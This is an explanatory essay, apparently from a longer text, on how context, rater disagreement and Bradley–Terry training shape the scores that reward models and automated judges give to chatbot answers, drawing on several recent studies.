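An answer's value also depends on the alternatives. Li and Zhao (2023), in *Pacos*, asked 647 people to choose an online seller for a Xiaomi scale from each of two lists. Sellers 3 and 4 appeared on both lists, described by price and reputation, but their competitors differed. On the first list, 45% of people chose seller 3 and 40% chose seller 4. On the second, 25% chose seller 3 and 53% chose seller 4. Under the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to longer lists, fixed scores cannot produce this reversal, because the ratio between the two sellers' shares depends only on the gap between their scores. Li and Zhao give three reasons for such reversals: competitors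 can change how much weight people put on price or reputation, competitors can make a seller look better or worse by comparison, and some people favour certain positions in a list.

Raters who rank several answers side by side, as OpenAI's contractors did, could be open to the same influences, though choosing a seller is simpler than judging a text. When a system picks the best of several drafts, its user sees only the chosen draft, so any effect the rejected drafts had on the scores is better treated as an error than as context.

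### Judgements that survive new facts

Suppose the editor says that answer A is better than B, then learns that the request came from a student with an exam in the morning and reverses the verdict. Sen (1967), in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments*, would have called the first verdict non-basic. In the passage Putnam quotes, a value judgement is basic to a person if no conceivable change in their factual assumptions would make them revise it. Sen's example of a judgement that may be non-basic is that a rise in national income indicates a better economic situation. Someone might take this back on learning that the poor had become poorer and the rich a lot richer. By contrast, a person's judgement against killing is basic if no facts would make them consider killing a human being justified.

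Sen was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer and the economist Lionel Robbins, who thought that reasoned argument had little or no place in disagreements about values. Sen replied that people can dispute a judgement that rests on facts by disputing those facts. They can also look for the judgement behind it. For example, someone may oppose expanding the money supply faster than national output because they think this causes inflation. Their opposition also rests on the judgement that governments should not cause inflation, which may itself rest on further facts.

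The editor's verdict that A is better than B has a similar structure. It rests on the belief that the explanation will appear in a newspaper and on the more basic judgement that an explanation should suit its readers. That judgement applies to the student too, but it doesn't determine which answer is better until we know who the readers are. Even this judgement might not hold if the asker wanted a clear explanation to make a dishonest advertisement more convincing.

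Some verdicts on particular answers depend less on who asks and why. If a version of A wrongly said that the 3% is the chance that the drug doesn't work, the correct version would be better for the journalist, the student and almost anyone else who typed the request. A teacher collecting typical mistakes, however, might prefer the wrong one. Sen argued that people can show a judgement to be non-basic by finding a case in which they would revise it, but can never show that it is basic, because nobody can consider every conceivable case.

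Developers can use a weaker standard than Sen's, because a verdict only has to hold for nearly everyone who sends the request. Verdicts on factual errors often meet this standard, so a context-free score can represent them well. But verdicts on length, tone and technical detail often depend on who is asking, and the score then reflects whichever asker the raters had in mind.

Sen also distinguished judgements that commit a speaker to a choice from judgements that only give a reason for one. A buyer who calls one thing "nicer" than another can still choose the other because it is cheaper. Similarly, the journalist and the student can agree that B is more exact than A and still choose differently.

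### Evaluating answers with the context filled in

Malaviya and colleagues investigated how often test requests lack the information needed to judge an answer, and how supplying it affects the verdicts. They drew 3,580 requests from five datasets used to evaluate language models, 2,500 of them from Chatbot Arena. They used GPT-4o to label the requests, allowing several labels for each. It labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective, 18% as incomplete ("What is the best team in the league?") and 2% as ambiguous ("What is a transformer?"). The team then used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify whether each request needed more context. All three classified 1,881 requests (53%) as needing it.

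For these requests, the researchers built a context from follow-up questions and answers. A request for a five-day Swiss itinerary, for instance, got questions about budget, preferred activities and travelling companions, each with a short list of possible answers. Language models wrote up to ten questions per request, and the team kept only those that all three models rated important, an average of 9.3. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question so that together the answers described one consistent user. The 251 people who checked the material for 154 of the requests rated about 76% of the questions important, and about 90% of the answer lists realistic, 80% diverse and 75% complete. The users are still invented by a language model, and it is unknown how closely they resemble the people who sent the requests.

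Three pairs of models that were close together in the Arena ranking in 2024 answered the requests, and evaluators chose the better answer under three conditions: nobody received the context, only the evaluators received it, or both the evaluators and the answering models received it. For each pair, five judge models compared answers to all 1,881 requests, and three human evaluators compared answers to each of 100 requests per condition. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the first and second model in each pair. The rest were ties.

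| Models compared | Evaluators | No context | Context for evaluators only | Context for models and evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Judges | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | Judges | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | Judges | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |
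| | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |

The second condition is the best test of context-free scoring, because the answers stay the same and only the evaluators' information changes. The judges' favourite changed in all three pairs, although Claude's original lead over Llama was only 0.3 points. The human favourite didn't change in any pair. The human favourite changed in two pairs in the third condition, but the models had written new answers, so this result mainly shows which model made better use of the context.

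Malaviya and colleagues suggest that automated judges check an answer against each stated condition, which magnifies small differences, while people more readily call a tie when both answers fit. Their results show that context can reverse automated rankings of the same answers, but they don't show that it reverses human rankings. The human comparison used at most 100 requests per pair, so it could easily have missed a moderate shift. A win rate can also stay the same while verdicts on individual requests change in both directions.

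Context also raised agreement between evaluators, measured as the average share who sided with the majority. On the same answers, agreement rose from 64–73% to 75–81% among judges, depending on the pair, and from 66–71% to 71–75% among people, though none of the three human increases was statistically significant. Small groups also score high on this measure by chance. If evaluators tossed coins and never declared a tie, groups of three would score 75% and groups of five 69%, so the human figures are close to what chance would produce. Human agreement was clearly higher, at 79–82%, on requests where one answer met more of the stated conditions than the other.

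The evaluators also explained their choices in writing. GPT-4o classified reasons about style, clarity, tone or length as surface-level, and reasons about relevance, correctness, completeness or fit with the context as content. Context lowered the share of surface-level reasons by 5 to 7 percentage points. Part of this drop comes from the design, since evaluators who have not seen a context cannot mention fit with it, and the human evaluators had to check both answers against every follow-up question before choosing. The label "surface-level" is also debatable, since A is the better answer for the journalist mostly because of its clarity and length.

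**The assumed user.** A model that receives no context still has to write for some kind of user. To find out what kind, Malaviya and colleagues collected up to 1,000 requests for each of several user characteristics and had GPT-4o answer them without context. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated, from 1 to 5, how relevant each answer would be to different users. The answers suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts. They also seemed to suit Western, middle-to-high-income, and young or middle-aged users best.

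The researchers compared Gemini's ratings with human ratings on 25 requests for each of three characteristics. The rank correlation was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income, so the income finding is the least reliable. If the pattern holds for p-values, an unprompted answer will look more like A than B, and the student will have to ask again.

### The same advice for people at different risk

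A poor match wastes some of the student's time, but in health or finance it can do much more harm. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much the safety of the same advice depends on who receives it. They used Reddit posts to write 48 questions that anyone might ask, on eight themes such as managing debt and buying a home. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems that made one another worse, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

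OpenAI's o3 model then scored the safety of each answer twice, once for a generic user and once for a client with a particular profile. Scores ran from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe) and were based on how likely and how severe any harm would be and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards. Answers scored about 5, or "safe", for the generic user and 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability. For clients with medium vulnerability, health advice fell to 4 while financial advice stayed about the same. For highly vulnerable clients, both fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe".

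The pattern held for all three answering models, but the same judge scored every answer, and Kempermann and colleagues did not check its scores against human experts. The judge may simply give advice a lower score whenever a profile describes hardship. The researchers trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

Even if the scores are accurate, a two-point drop doesn't by itself reverse a preference between answers. If every answer to a question lost two points for a vulnerable client, a developer could still use a context-free score to pick the best one. The drop matters when the developer uses the score to decide whether an answer is safe enough to send. It could also change which answer is best if some answers lost more than others, as seems likely when one tells the reader to see a doctor and another doesn't.

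In *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (2025), Wu, Sun and colleagues measured how much answers improve when a chatbot knows about the user. They built 14,000 scenarios from Reddit posts and synthetic examples, covering seven areas of life. In one, an anxious 23-year-old asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love. Six language models answered with and without a profile of up to ten facts about the user, including age, profession, health and emotional state. The average score was 2.8 out of 5 without the profile and 4.0 with it. Some improvement was to be expected, because one of the three scoring criteria was how well an answer fitted the user's circumstances. But the gain indicates that the models could write better answers for these users once they had the facts.

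### Guessing, covering several cases, or asking

Many requests imply their context, which makes these difficulties matter less. Someone who asks for the distribution of the p-value under H₀ has shown that A would be too simple. For 47% of requests in Malaviya and colleagues' sample, at least one of the three models classified the request as needing no more context. Guessing the context works well when the people who send a given request are much alike, or when a wrong guess does little harm. The student who receives A can ask for a more technical answer and lose only a few seconds. Guessing works badly when the relevant fact is unusual and can't be inferred from the wording, as with the coffee drinker's blood pressure.

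Users may also volunteer the facts. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question, ranked either by how relevant professionals considered them or by how likely regular chatbot users said they were to mention them. The choice of ranking made no significant difference, because the two lists shared, on average, 4.5 of their top five facts for health themes and 3.75 for financial ones. With five facts in the question, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, but it was still about a point below the score from a judge that did not see the profile. Users may also type different facts from the ones they say they would mention.

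An answer can also cover several cases. A and B together come to about 110 words, so a chatbot could send both, under the headings "In brief" and "Formal definition", with little extra reading for either person. For the coffee drinker, one sentence beginning "If you have high blood pressure" might be enough. But the length grows quickly with the number of facts that matter. Malaviya and colleagues' Swiss itinerary has three possible budgets, four kinds of activity and four kinds of company, which makes 48 combinations even without considering children's ages or the weather. Readers also have to recognise which case applies to them, and the woman in CIP's scenario may well skip a paragraph that begins "If you are having a manic episode".

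When there are too many cases to cover, the chatbot can ask the user questions. Wu and colleagues built a system that plans which facts to ask about first and waits to answer until it has enough. It asked 2.7 questions on average and raised safety scores by 31.6% over the same models without it, compared with 43.2% when the models had the full profile from the start. Answering a few questions first is worthwhile for someone deciding whether to leave a partner or how to deal with a debt, but not for someone who wants a definition, and some people will not want to tell a chatbot about their mental health. Asking helps only if the model can use the reply. When Malaviya and colleagues told GPT-4o about the user, the quality of its answers still varied from one kind of user to another, especially when the users differed in how long or detailed an answer they wanted.

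Single-turn scoring has trouble valuing a clarifying question. If a judge compares answer A with "Is this for an article or an exam?", only A explains what a p-value is. The question's value depends on the user's reply and the answer that follows, and neither exists yet. To reward useful questions, a developer has to score the whole conversation, which means waiting for real users to reply or simulating their replies.

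## Disagreement between raters and what scores do with it

Raters often disagree about which of two answers is better, even when they know who is asking. Developers usually take the majority, mean or median of the judgements and treat this pooled label as correct. How much it leaves out depends on why the raters disagreed.

### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose two raters compare answers A and B to the p-value request, and one chooses A and the other B. Their disagreement has at least four possible explanations, and a different check would reveal each.

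| Source | What happened | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One rater misread B and thought it contained a mistake | The rater switches after a second, careful reading |
| Unclear request | One rater pictured a journalist and the other a student | Both choose the same answer once they know who is asking |
| Inconsistency | One rater has no firm view | The rater chooses differently a week later |
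| Settled difference | Both pictured a journalist, but one cares more about brevity and the other about exactness | Both choices survive all of the other checks |

Pooling labels handles independent errors well, because ten raters seldom misread the same sentence, and it also handles inconsistency well if the raters all lean the same way. It handles unclear requests less well. If six raters picture a journalist and four picture a student, the majority label favours A, which is the wrong answer for every student. If the raters have lasting differences in taste, the majority label reflects only the larger group's taste.

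The rate at which raters agree isn't enough to tell whether they have different tastes or are each inconsistent. OpenAI's contractors, for example, agreed 72.6% of the time. Suppose that on every pair they all leaned towards the same answer but each chose it only 84% of the time. Two contractors would then agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%, of comparisons. But the rate would be the same if 84% of contractors always chose one answer and 16% always chose the other. To tell the cases apart, OpenAI would have to show the same people the same pairs again. Contractors with firm tastes would repeat every choice, while inconsistent ones would repeat only about 73% of theirs.

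### What raters disagree about

Public preference datasets long showed no disagreement between raters, because they had one rater per pair or included only pooled labels. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgements behind two of them. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers, with four raters for each pair. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers called a pair "diverging" if raters preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, whose creators had left the most disputed examples out of the original release.

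The team then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories, grouped into four classes. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Answers interpret the request differently | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
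| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or mistaken answers | 14% | 24% |

In one underspecified request, the user tells the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. One answer describes the server in the first person, and the other imitates its command prompt. The example for length is a request for advice on whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, which one model answered in 356 words and another in 53. The example for complexity is an explanation of Schrödinger's cat, where the better answer depends on how much physics the reader knows, just as the choice between A and B depends on how much statistics the reader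 knows.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. They attribute over 75% of cases at least partly to factors such as length, complexity and different readings of the request. Three of them tested the categories by labelling 50 further pairs from each dataset, and their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The labels are better evidence of how two answers differ than of why a rater chose one of them. Almost any two answers differ in length, so some disagreements may be attributed to length when they had other causes.

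The categories don't exactly match the four sources of disagreement either. A rater who prefers the shorter answer may always like short answers, or may have pictured an asker in a hurry. Only the first is a settled difference, since a description of the asker could resolve the second. There is also no category for raters who would have chosen differently on another day, and nobody could detect them from a single judgement per rater.

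### Judgements without a stable preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should find out whether a rater's judgement expresses a preference at all before deciding how to pool it. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave answers close to random. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call these responses non-attitudes, and they find that survey results can change dramatically when people are allowed to answer "I don't know".

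People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever seems relevant. In experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, some people chose one option over another but put a higher value on the one they had rejected. A rater can likewise honestly prefer A in a comparison and give B the higher rating. Other raters have firm views but understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Asking them again would not reveal this, because each would keep giving the same answer. A clearer instruction would fix the problem, whereas averaging their scores would mix measurements of three different qualities.

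Ghafouri and colleagues suggest testing whether raters' preferences are stable by repeating questions later, rewording them and changing the order of the answers. They applied consistency checks to two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Leaving out the same number of raters at random would also change some verdicts, because a close majority can depend on one vote. But random removal should not move the average ratings in any particular direction, and the researchers report that the inconsistency is biased in one direction.

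They don't claim that all ratings are like this. Raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and someone who chooses A in 75% of situations has a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on. Inconsistency also doesn't prove indifference. An editor who has thought hard about readability and exactness, and considers A and B to be on a par in Chang's sense, may choose A today and B tomorrow. Those choices would look the same on record as the choices of a rater who never read the answers.

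People's expectations can also affect their ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people did three tasks with a chatbot. A web page described the model correctly to some of them, and as stronger or weaker than it was to others. Before starting, people who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a weaker one. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close, even though the description had no effect on the quality of the finished work.

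Morabito and colleagues conclude that the preference data behind public leaderboards measure expectations at least as much as they measure models. Their experiment supports this conclusion less well than it supports their narrower finding, because participants rated their overall impression of a model rather than single answers. Chatbot Arena also hides the models' names until after the vote, which removes the particular cue the researchers manipulated.

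### How reward models and judges treat split votes

A useful score would distinguish pairs of answers on which raters agree from pairs on which they split. To test whether reward models do this, Zhang and colleagues trained several on Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, using either the majority label for each pair or every rater's label separately. For about 500 new pairs from each dataset, they then used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert each model's scores into a predicted probability that a rater would choose the higher-scoring answer. The table gives the average probabilities.

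| Raters' judgements | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preference | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Mostly ties | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Split vote | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Split vote with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

Trained on majority labels, the MultiPref model was as confident on split votes as on clear ones. The higher-scored answer led by about 1.4 points when raters disagreed and 1.3 points when they agreed. The HelpSteer2 model was only slightly less confident on split votes. Both models were less confident about ties, so they had learned something about which pairs raters found similar. But they largely failed to distinguish pairs that raters judged the same way from pairs on which raters had opposite preferences.

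Training on every label should help in principle, because if two raters choose A and two choose B, the average loss for that pair is lowest when the model predicts 50%. But the models became less confident about all kinds of pairs, including the clear ones. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to predict a spread of rewards instead of one value, and it was considerably better at telling split votes from clear ones, so the answers do contain clues to disagreement. The experiments used one small language model, and only 74 of the MultiPref test pairs and 69 of the HelpSteer2 pairs had strong preferences on both sides.

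Automated judges showed the same tendency, consistently naming a winner even when people disagreed. A developer may deliberately have a chatbot ask for clarification whenever a request is unclear, or refuse whenever a substantial share of users think it should. A judge may count these replies as losses even if half the raters would have voted for them. When developers train on such scores, they push the chatbot towards the replies the judge favours.

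### Twenty-five raters for every answer

With four raters, a three-to-one vote could mean that 75% of people prefer A, or that nearly everyone does and one rater made a mistake. Jiang and colleagues therefore collected 25 judgements for each item in a study of open-ended requests. They took 50 requests from their Infinity-Chat collection and chose 15 varied answers to each by sorting the output of many models into 15 clusters and picking one answer per cluster. Twenty-five people rated each answer from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 ratings. Comparisons of ten pairs of answers per request added another 12,500 judgements.

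The 2,296 raters all spoke English as their first language, and nearly three-quarters were American or British. They rated how well an answer achieved "the user's goal" without a description of the user. In the comparisons, a single option covered both answers that were similar and answers that were hard to compare, so a rater who thought two poems equally good ticked the same box as one who couldn't rank them.

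The researchers compared the average human ratings with scores from three kinds of model:

- *56 language models*, scored by perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text. More predictable answers counted as better.
- *6 reward models* that ranked highly on RewardBench.
- *4 judges*, made by giving two rubrics each to GPT-4o and Prometheus, an open model trained for judging. One rubric covered overall quality and the other covered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

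They measured how well scores matched ratings by correlation, which is 1 if the two rise together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. In the text they refer to Pearson's correlation, which uses the values themselves, but in the captions to their results they refer to Spearman's, which uses only the rank order. On all 750 answers, the average correlation was 0.36 for the language models, 0.33 for the reward models and 0.31 for the judges. So measuring how predictable a text was worked about as well, on average, as using models built or prompted to assess quality. But individual results varied widely. The reward models ranged from 0.08 to 0.46, and GPT-4o scored 0.43 with the overall rubric and 0.33 with the other.

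Jiang and colleagues then repeated the analysis on answers of similar quality and on answers the raters disagreed about. They selected each group in several ways, and the table gives the range of results. The "similar" groups contain the 40% of answers whose average ratings were closest together.

| Scores from | All answers | Similar, selected across all requests | Similar, selected within each request | 120 most disputed | 60 most disputed |
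|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.36 | 0.15–0.27 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.06–0.29 | about 0–0.18 |
| Reward models | 0.33 | 0.10–0.16 | 0.28–0.33 | 0.23–0.36 | 0.08–0.32 |
| Judges | 0.31 | 0.09–0.12 | 0.21–0.24 | 0.25–0.34 | 0.12–0.33 |

The researchers conclude that all three kinds of model are less aligned with people on similar answers and on answers that raters disagree about. They attribute this to the common assumption that everyone shares a single notion of quality.

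### Why the correlations would fall anyway

A correlation can fall without the scores getting any worse. Suppose that a score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, and that the average human rating measures true quality exactly. If T is the variance of true quality among the answers and E is the variance of the error, the correlation between score and rating is

r = √(T / (T + E))

If T and E are equal, r is 0.71. If we then keep only answers of similar quality, so that T falls to a quarter while the errors stay the same size, the correlation drops to √(0.25 / 1.25), or 0.45. The same is true of any imperfect measure. For example, height predicts success at basketball much better among all adults than among professional players, who are nearly all tall.

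This effect seems large enough to explain most of the drop for similar answers, without much need to assume a special weakness on them. In the main analysis, Jiang and colleagues removed answers with unusually high or low average ratings. The strictest version kept 598 of the 750 answers, and the average correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 for language models and from 0.33 to 0.21 for reward models. If average ratings follow a bell curve, keeping the middle 80% leaves about 44% of the variance. Applied to the correlations on all answers, the formula then predicts 0.25 for the language models and 0.23 for the reward models. For GPT-4o with the overall rubric, it predicts 0.30, and the actual figure was 0.28. This check is rough because real ratings don't follow a perfect bell curve.

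Both ways of selecting similar answers support the same conclusion. When the researchers chose the most similar answers from the whole pool, all the correlations fell sharply. When they chose the most similar answers to each request, the overall range stayed wider because the averages still differed between requests. The correlations for language models and reward models hardly changed, though those for the judges fell by about a quarter.

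The evidence on disputed answers is weaker than the conclusion suggests. On the 120 most disputed answers, the correlations averaged 0.31 for reward models and 0.29 for judges across the six ways of measuring disagreement, barely lower than on all answers. Only the language models' perplexity scores had clearly lower correlations. The averages for reward models and judges fell further on the 60 most disputed answers, to 0.17 and 0.24, but a correlation based on 60 answers has a standard error of about 0.13. Disputed answers also tend to have a narrow range of average ratings. If 25 raters are spread evenly over the five possible ratings, the average is 3, and it can approach 1 or 5 only if most of them agree.

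The comparisons of pairs have a further problem. Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement about a pair as

1 − (votes for the more popular answer + half the ties) / all votes

If 13 raters prefer one answer and 12 prefer the other, the disagreement score is 0.48. If all 25 raters call the answers similar, the score is 0.50, so a unanimous tie counts as more disputed than an almost even split. On the 325 of 500 pairs ranked as most disputed, the correlation for GPT-4o with the overall rubric fell from 0.24 to 0.03, but raters may have agreed that the answers in some of those pairs were equally good.

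A correlation also can't show whether reward models give very different scores to answers that people rate about equally, which is the researchers' main worry. Doubling every score would double the gaps between answers and leave the correlation unchanged. Zhang and colleagues measured the gaps directly, so their experiment is better evidence on this point, even though it had far fewer raters per pair.

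None of this makes the scores more useful for choosing between answers of similar average quality. If a chatbot writes eight such drafts, ordinary scoring errors can decide which one the user receives. This does little harm if each user would find all eight about equally good, but it matters much more if the averages are similar because half the users love one draft and half love another.

### Comparing judges with people on equal terms

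Researchers usually test a judge by measuring how closely it agrees with the pooled label. To decide whether the result is good enough, they may compare it with how closely people agree with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison favours the judge, because the judge has to match an average of several ratings while each person has to match other individuals. An average contains less random variation than a single rating, so it is easier to match.

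Their remedy is a matched human baseline. They hold out one rater, take the median of the others' ratings, and measure how well the held-out rater agrees with it. They repeat this for every rater, so they can compare a judge with a person who had nearly the same task. They tested the method on 1,163 summaries of computer code with three raters each, 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on what a change to a program does and why) with six raters, and 124 pieces of code that nine students rated for readability.

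The table shows how the baseline affects the interpretation of agreement in three cases. The values are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

| Texts and criterion | Judge and pooled label | Raters with one another | Held-out rater and the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code readability, all texts | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
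| Commit messages, explaining why, most disputed half | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Summaries of Java code, adequacy of content, most disputed 4% | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Mistral Large, the judge for readability, seemed to do better than people but did worse than them on the matched comparison, though the difference was not statistically significant. On disputed commit messages, GPT-4's apparent lead of 0.24 shrank to 0.06, which was not significant either. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo still appeared far better than a person.

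**Selecting items on which people disagree.** The remaining lead can arise from the way researchers choose disputed items. Suppose three people rate a summary 1, 3 and 5. If each person is compared with the median of the other two ratings, the person who gave it 1 is compared with 4 and the person who gave it 5 with 2, so both miss by three points. A judge that answered 3 without reading the summary would match the pooled label exactly. The summary is in the disputed group only because these three people rated it differently, so they are bound to do badly on it, while the judge's rating played no part in the selection.

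He and colleagues used two controls for this. Each commit message had six raters, so they used three to identify disputed messages and the other three for the comparison. GPT-4's lead then fell to 0.03. The code summaries had only three raters, so they put one in the judge's place and used the other two to identify disputed summaries. This human "judge" appeared to beat the matched baseline by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python code, more than GPT-4-turbo's leads of 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries.

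Over all items, the matched baseline beat the judge on all nine combinations of text and criterion, by 0.03 to 0.30. Newer models did not consistently close the gap. The team tried two systems that combine several judging agents and three models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which newer versions have since replaced. Each of the five agreed with the pooled label more closely than the original judge in at most four of the nine comparisons. On readability, however, the two multi-agent systems reached 0.52 and 0.46, about level with the matched baseline of 0.40 given sampling error.

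These results may not carry over to poems or personal advice. People who read a commit message mostly want to understand the change, so their disagreements may have less to do with purpose or taste. The matched baseline also keeps the pooled label as the target. It shows whether a judge predicts the rest of the panel as well as a person does, but not whether the panel's median is a good standard when its members want different things.

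He and colleagues also propose Human-Ceiling Agreement, a summary measure that compares the judge with each rater instead of with pooled labels and gives more weight to items on which raters agree. A judge scores 0 if it does no better than random ratings and 1 if it is as close to individual raters as they are to one another. On the question of why a change was made, the most disputed half of the commit messages gets only 17% of the weight. This weighting makes sense if disagreement is mostly noise, but if disagreement reflects settled differences, the measure gives the least weight to the cases in which the choice of a standard matters most.

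### When raters agree and judges still fail

Human disagreement can't explain a judge's failures on items where people agree. On code summaries that all three people rated the same, the five newer systems' agreement with that rating (alpha) was 0.52 to 0.68 for adequacy of content and 0.20 to 0.40 for fluency. The human baseline of 1.00 is too strict, because the summaries were chosen for these three people's perfect agreement, and a fourth person would not have matched them every time. Agreement measures also become unreliable when nearly all items have the same rating, which He and colleagues give as the reason for some very low figures on unanimous commit messages. Even allowing for both problems, the gap for fluency is large.

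A smaller study doesn't have this selection problem. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people rate 300 answers from 0 to 100, and used all 300 in the analysis. The average correlation between two people was 0.967. Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, rated the same answers with a detailed rubric, but their correlations with the average human rating were only 0.275 and 0.340. On average, Llama's ratings were 23 points too high and Qwen's almost 10.

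The human raters agreed very closely, probably in part because of the material. The answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards and makes many obvious mistakes. Many of the questions also concerned facts, mathematics or reasoning, where raters can check an answer. The result shows that a judge can fail even when people share a standard, but it provides little evidence about how the strongest current models would do.

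Tiwari also had each judge rate every answer three times. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. These judges were very consistent but often wrong. Repeating a judgement can reveal random variation, but not a consistent bias such as rating confident nonsense too highly. Nor would it reveal the bias of a human rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative.

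Repeating the same question is also an easy test of consistency, because judges contradict themselves much more often when the presentation changes. Zheng and colleagues found this when they swapped the order of the answers. A person who changed their mind so easily would fail the tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose for a stable preference. A developer who trains a reward model on a judge's verdicts may therefore be training it on preferences that the judge doesn't consistently have.

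### A perfect score for a divided panel

These experiments show that many current scorers match people's judgements poorly, and that some reward models are about as confident on split votes as on clear ones. They can't show that a single score is impossible, because every target in the correlation and agreement tests is itself a single score. The average of 25 ratings is a context-free number r(x, y), and a reward model that always predicted it would have a correlation of 1 on every group of answers, even when the answers were similar or disputed.

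A reward model that predicted average ratings exactly could still misrepresent every rater. Suppose 13 of 25 people give answer A a 5 and answer B a 1, and the other 12 do the opposite. The averages are 3.08 for A and 2.92 for B. The model would score both answers as mediocre and almost equal, although every rater thought one was excellent and the other terrible.

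## What a reward model learns from people who want different things

If the 25 people in the divided panel compare answers A and B instead of rating them, the reward model receives only 13 votes for A and 12 for B. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these votes into a gap of ln(13/12), or 0.08 points. The gap would be the same if all 25 had found the answers nearly equal and chosen almost at random. With two answers, the higher score at least goes to the one that more people prefer, but with three or more, an answer can score higher than another that more people prefer to it.

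### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's judgement but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. It can be the rater's identity, the reader they pictured, the instruction they were following or a passing mood. The paper writes the value of an answer a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, but the learned score r(a) depends only on the answer.

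In the model, each rater chooses the answer with the higher value given z, and tosses a coin if the values are equal. The reward model can learn only from how often raters choose one answer over another. Suppose 60% of the users who compare answers to the p-value request are journalists and 40% are students. The journalists rank the short answer A first, the technical answer B second and the long calculation C last. The students rank B first, C second and A last.

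A then wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, for an average win rate of 0.6. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 0.7. C wins 40% against A and none against B, for an average of 0.2. This average win rate is the Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in 18th-century France.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda counts. B therefore gets the highest score, although 60% of users like A best. The scores that minimise the loss are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, and they predict some of the users' choices badly.

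| Comparison | Actual choices | Prediction from the learned scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The theorem holds because each answer's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual ones when the loss is lowest. A's predicted win rates, 42% and 78%, add up to 120%, and so do its actual ones. The totals match because the slope of the loss with respect to an answer's score is its predicted total minus its actual total, and this slope is zero at the lowest loss. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted chance against every rival, so an answer with a higher score also has a higher predicted total. The order of the scores must therefore match the order of the actual totals.

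If the developer removes C from the data, A beats B by 60% to 40% and scores 0.41 points higher, though no user has changed their mind about A or B. B had come first only because the data included C, which everyone thought worse than B and some thought better than A.

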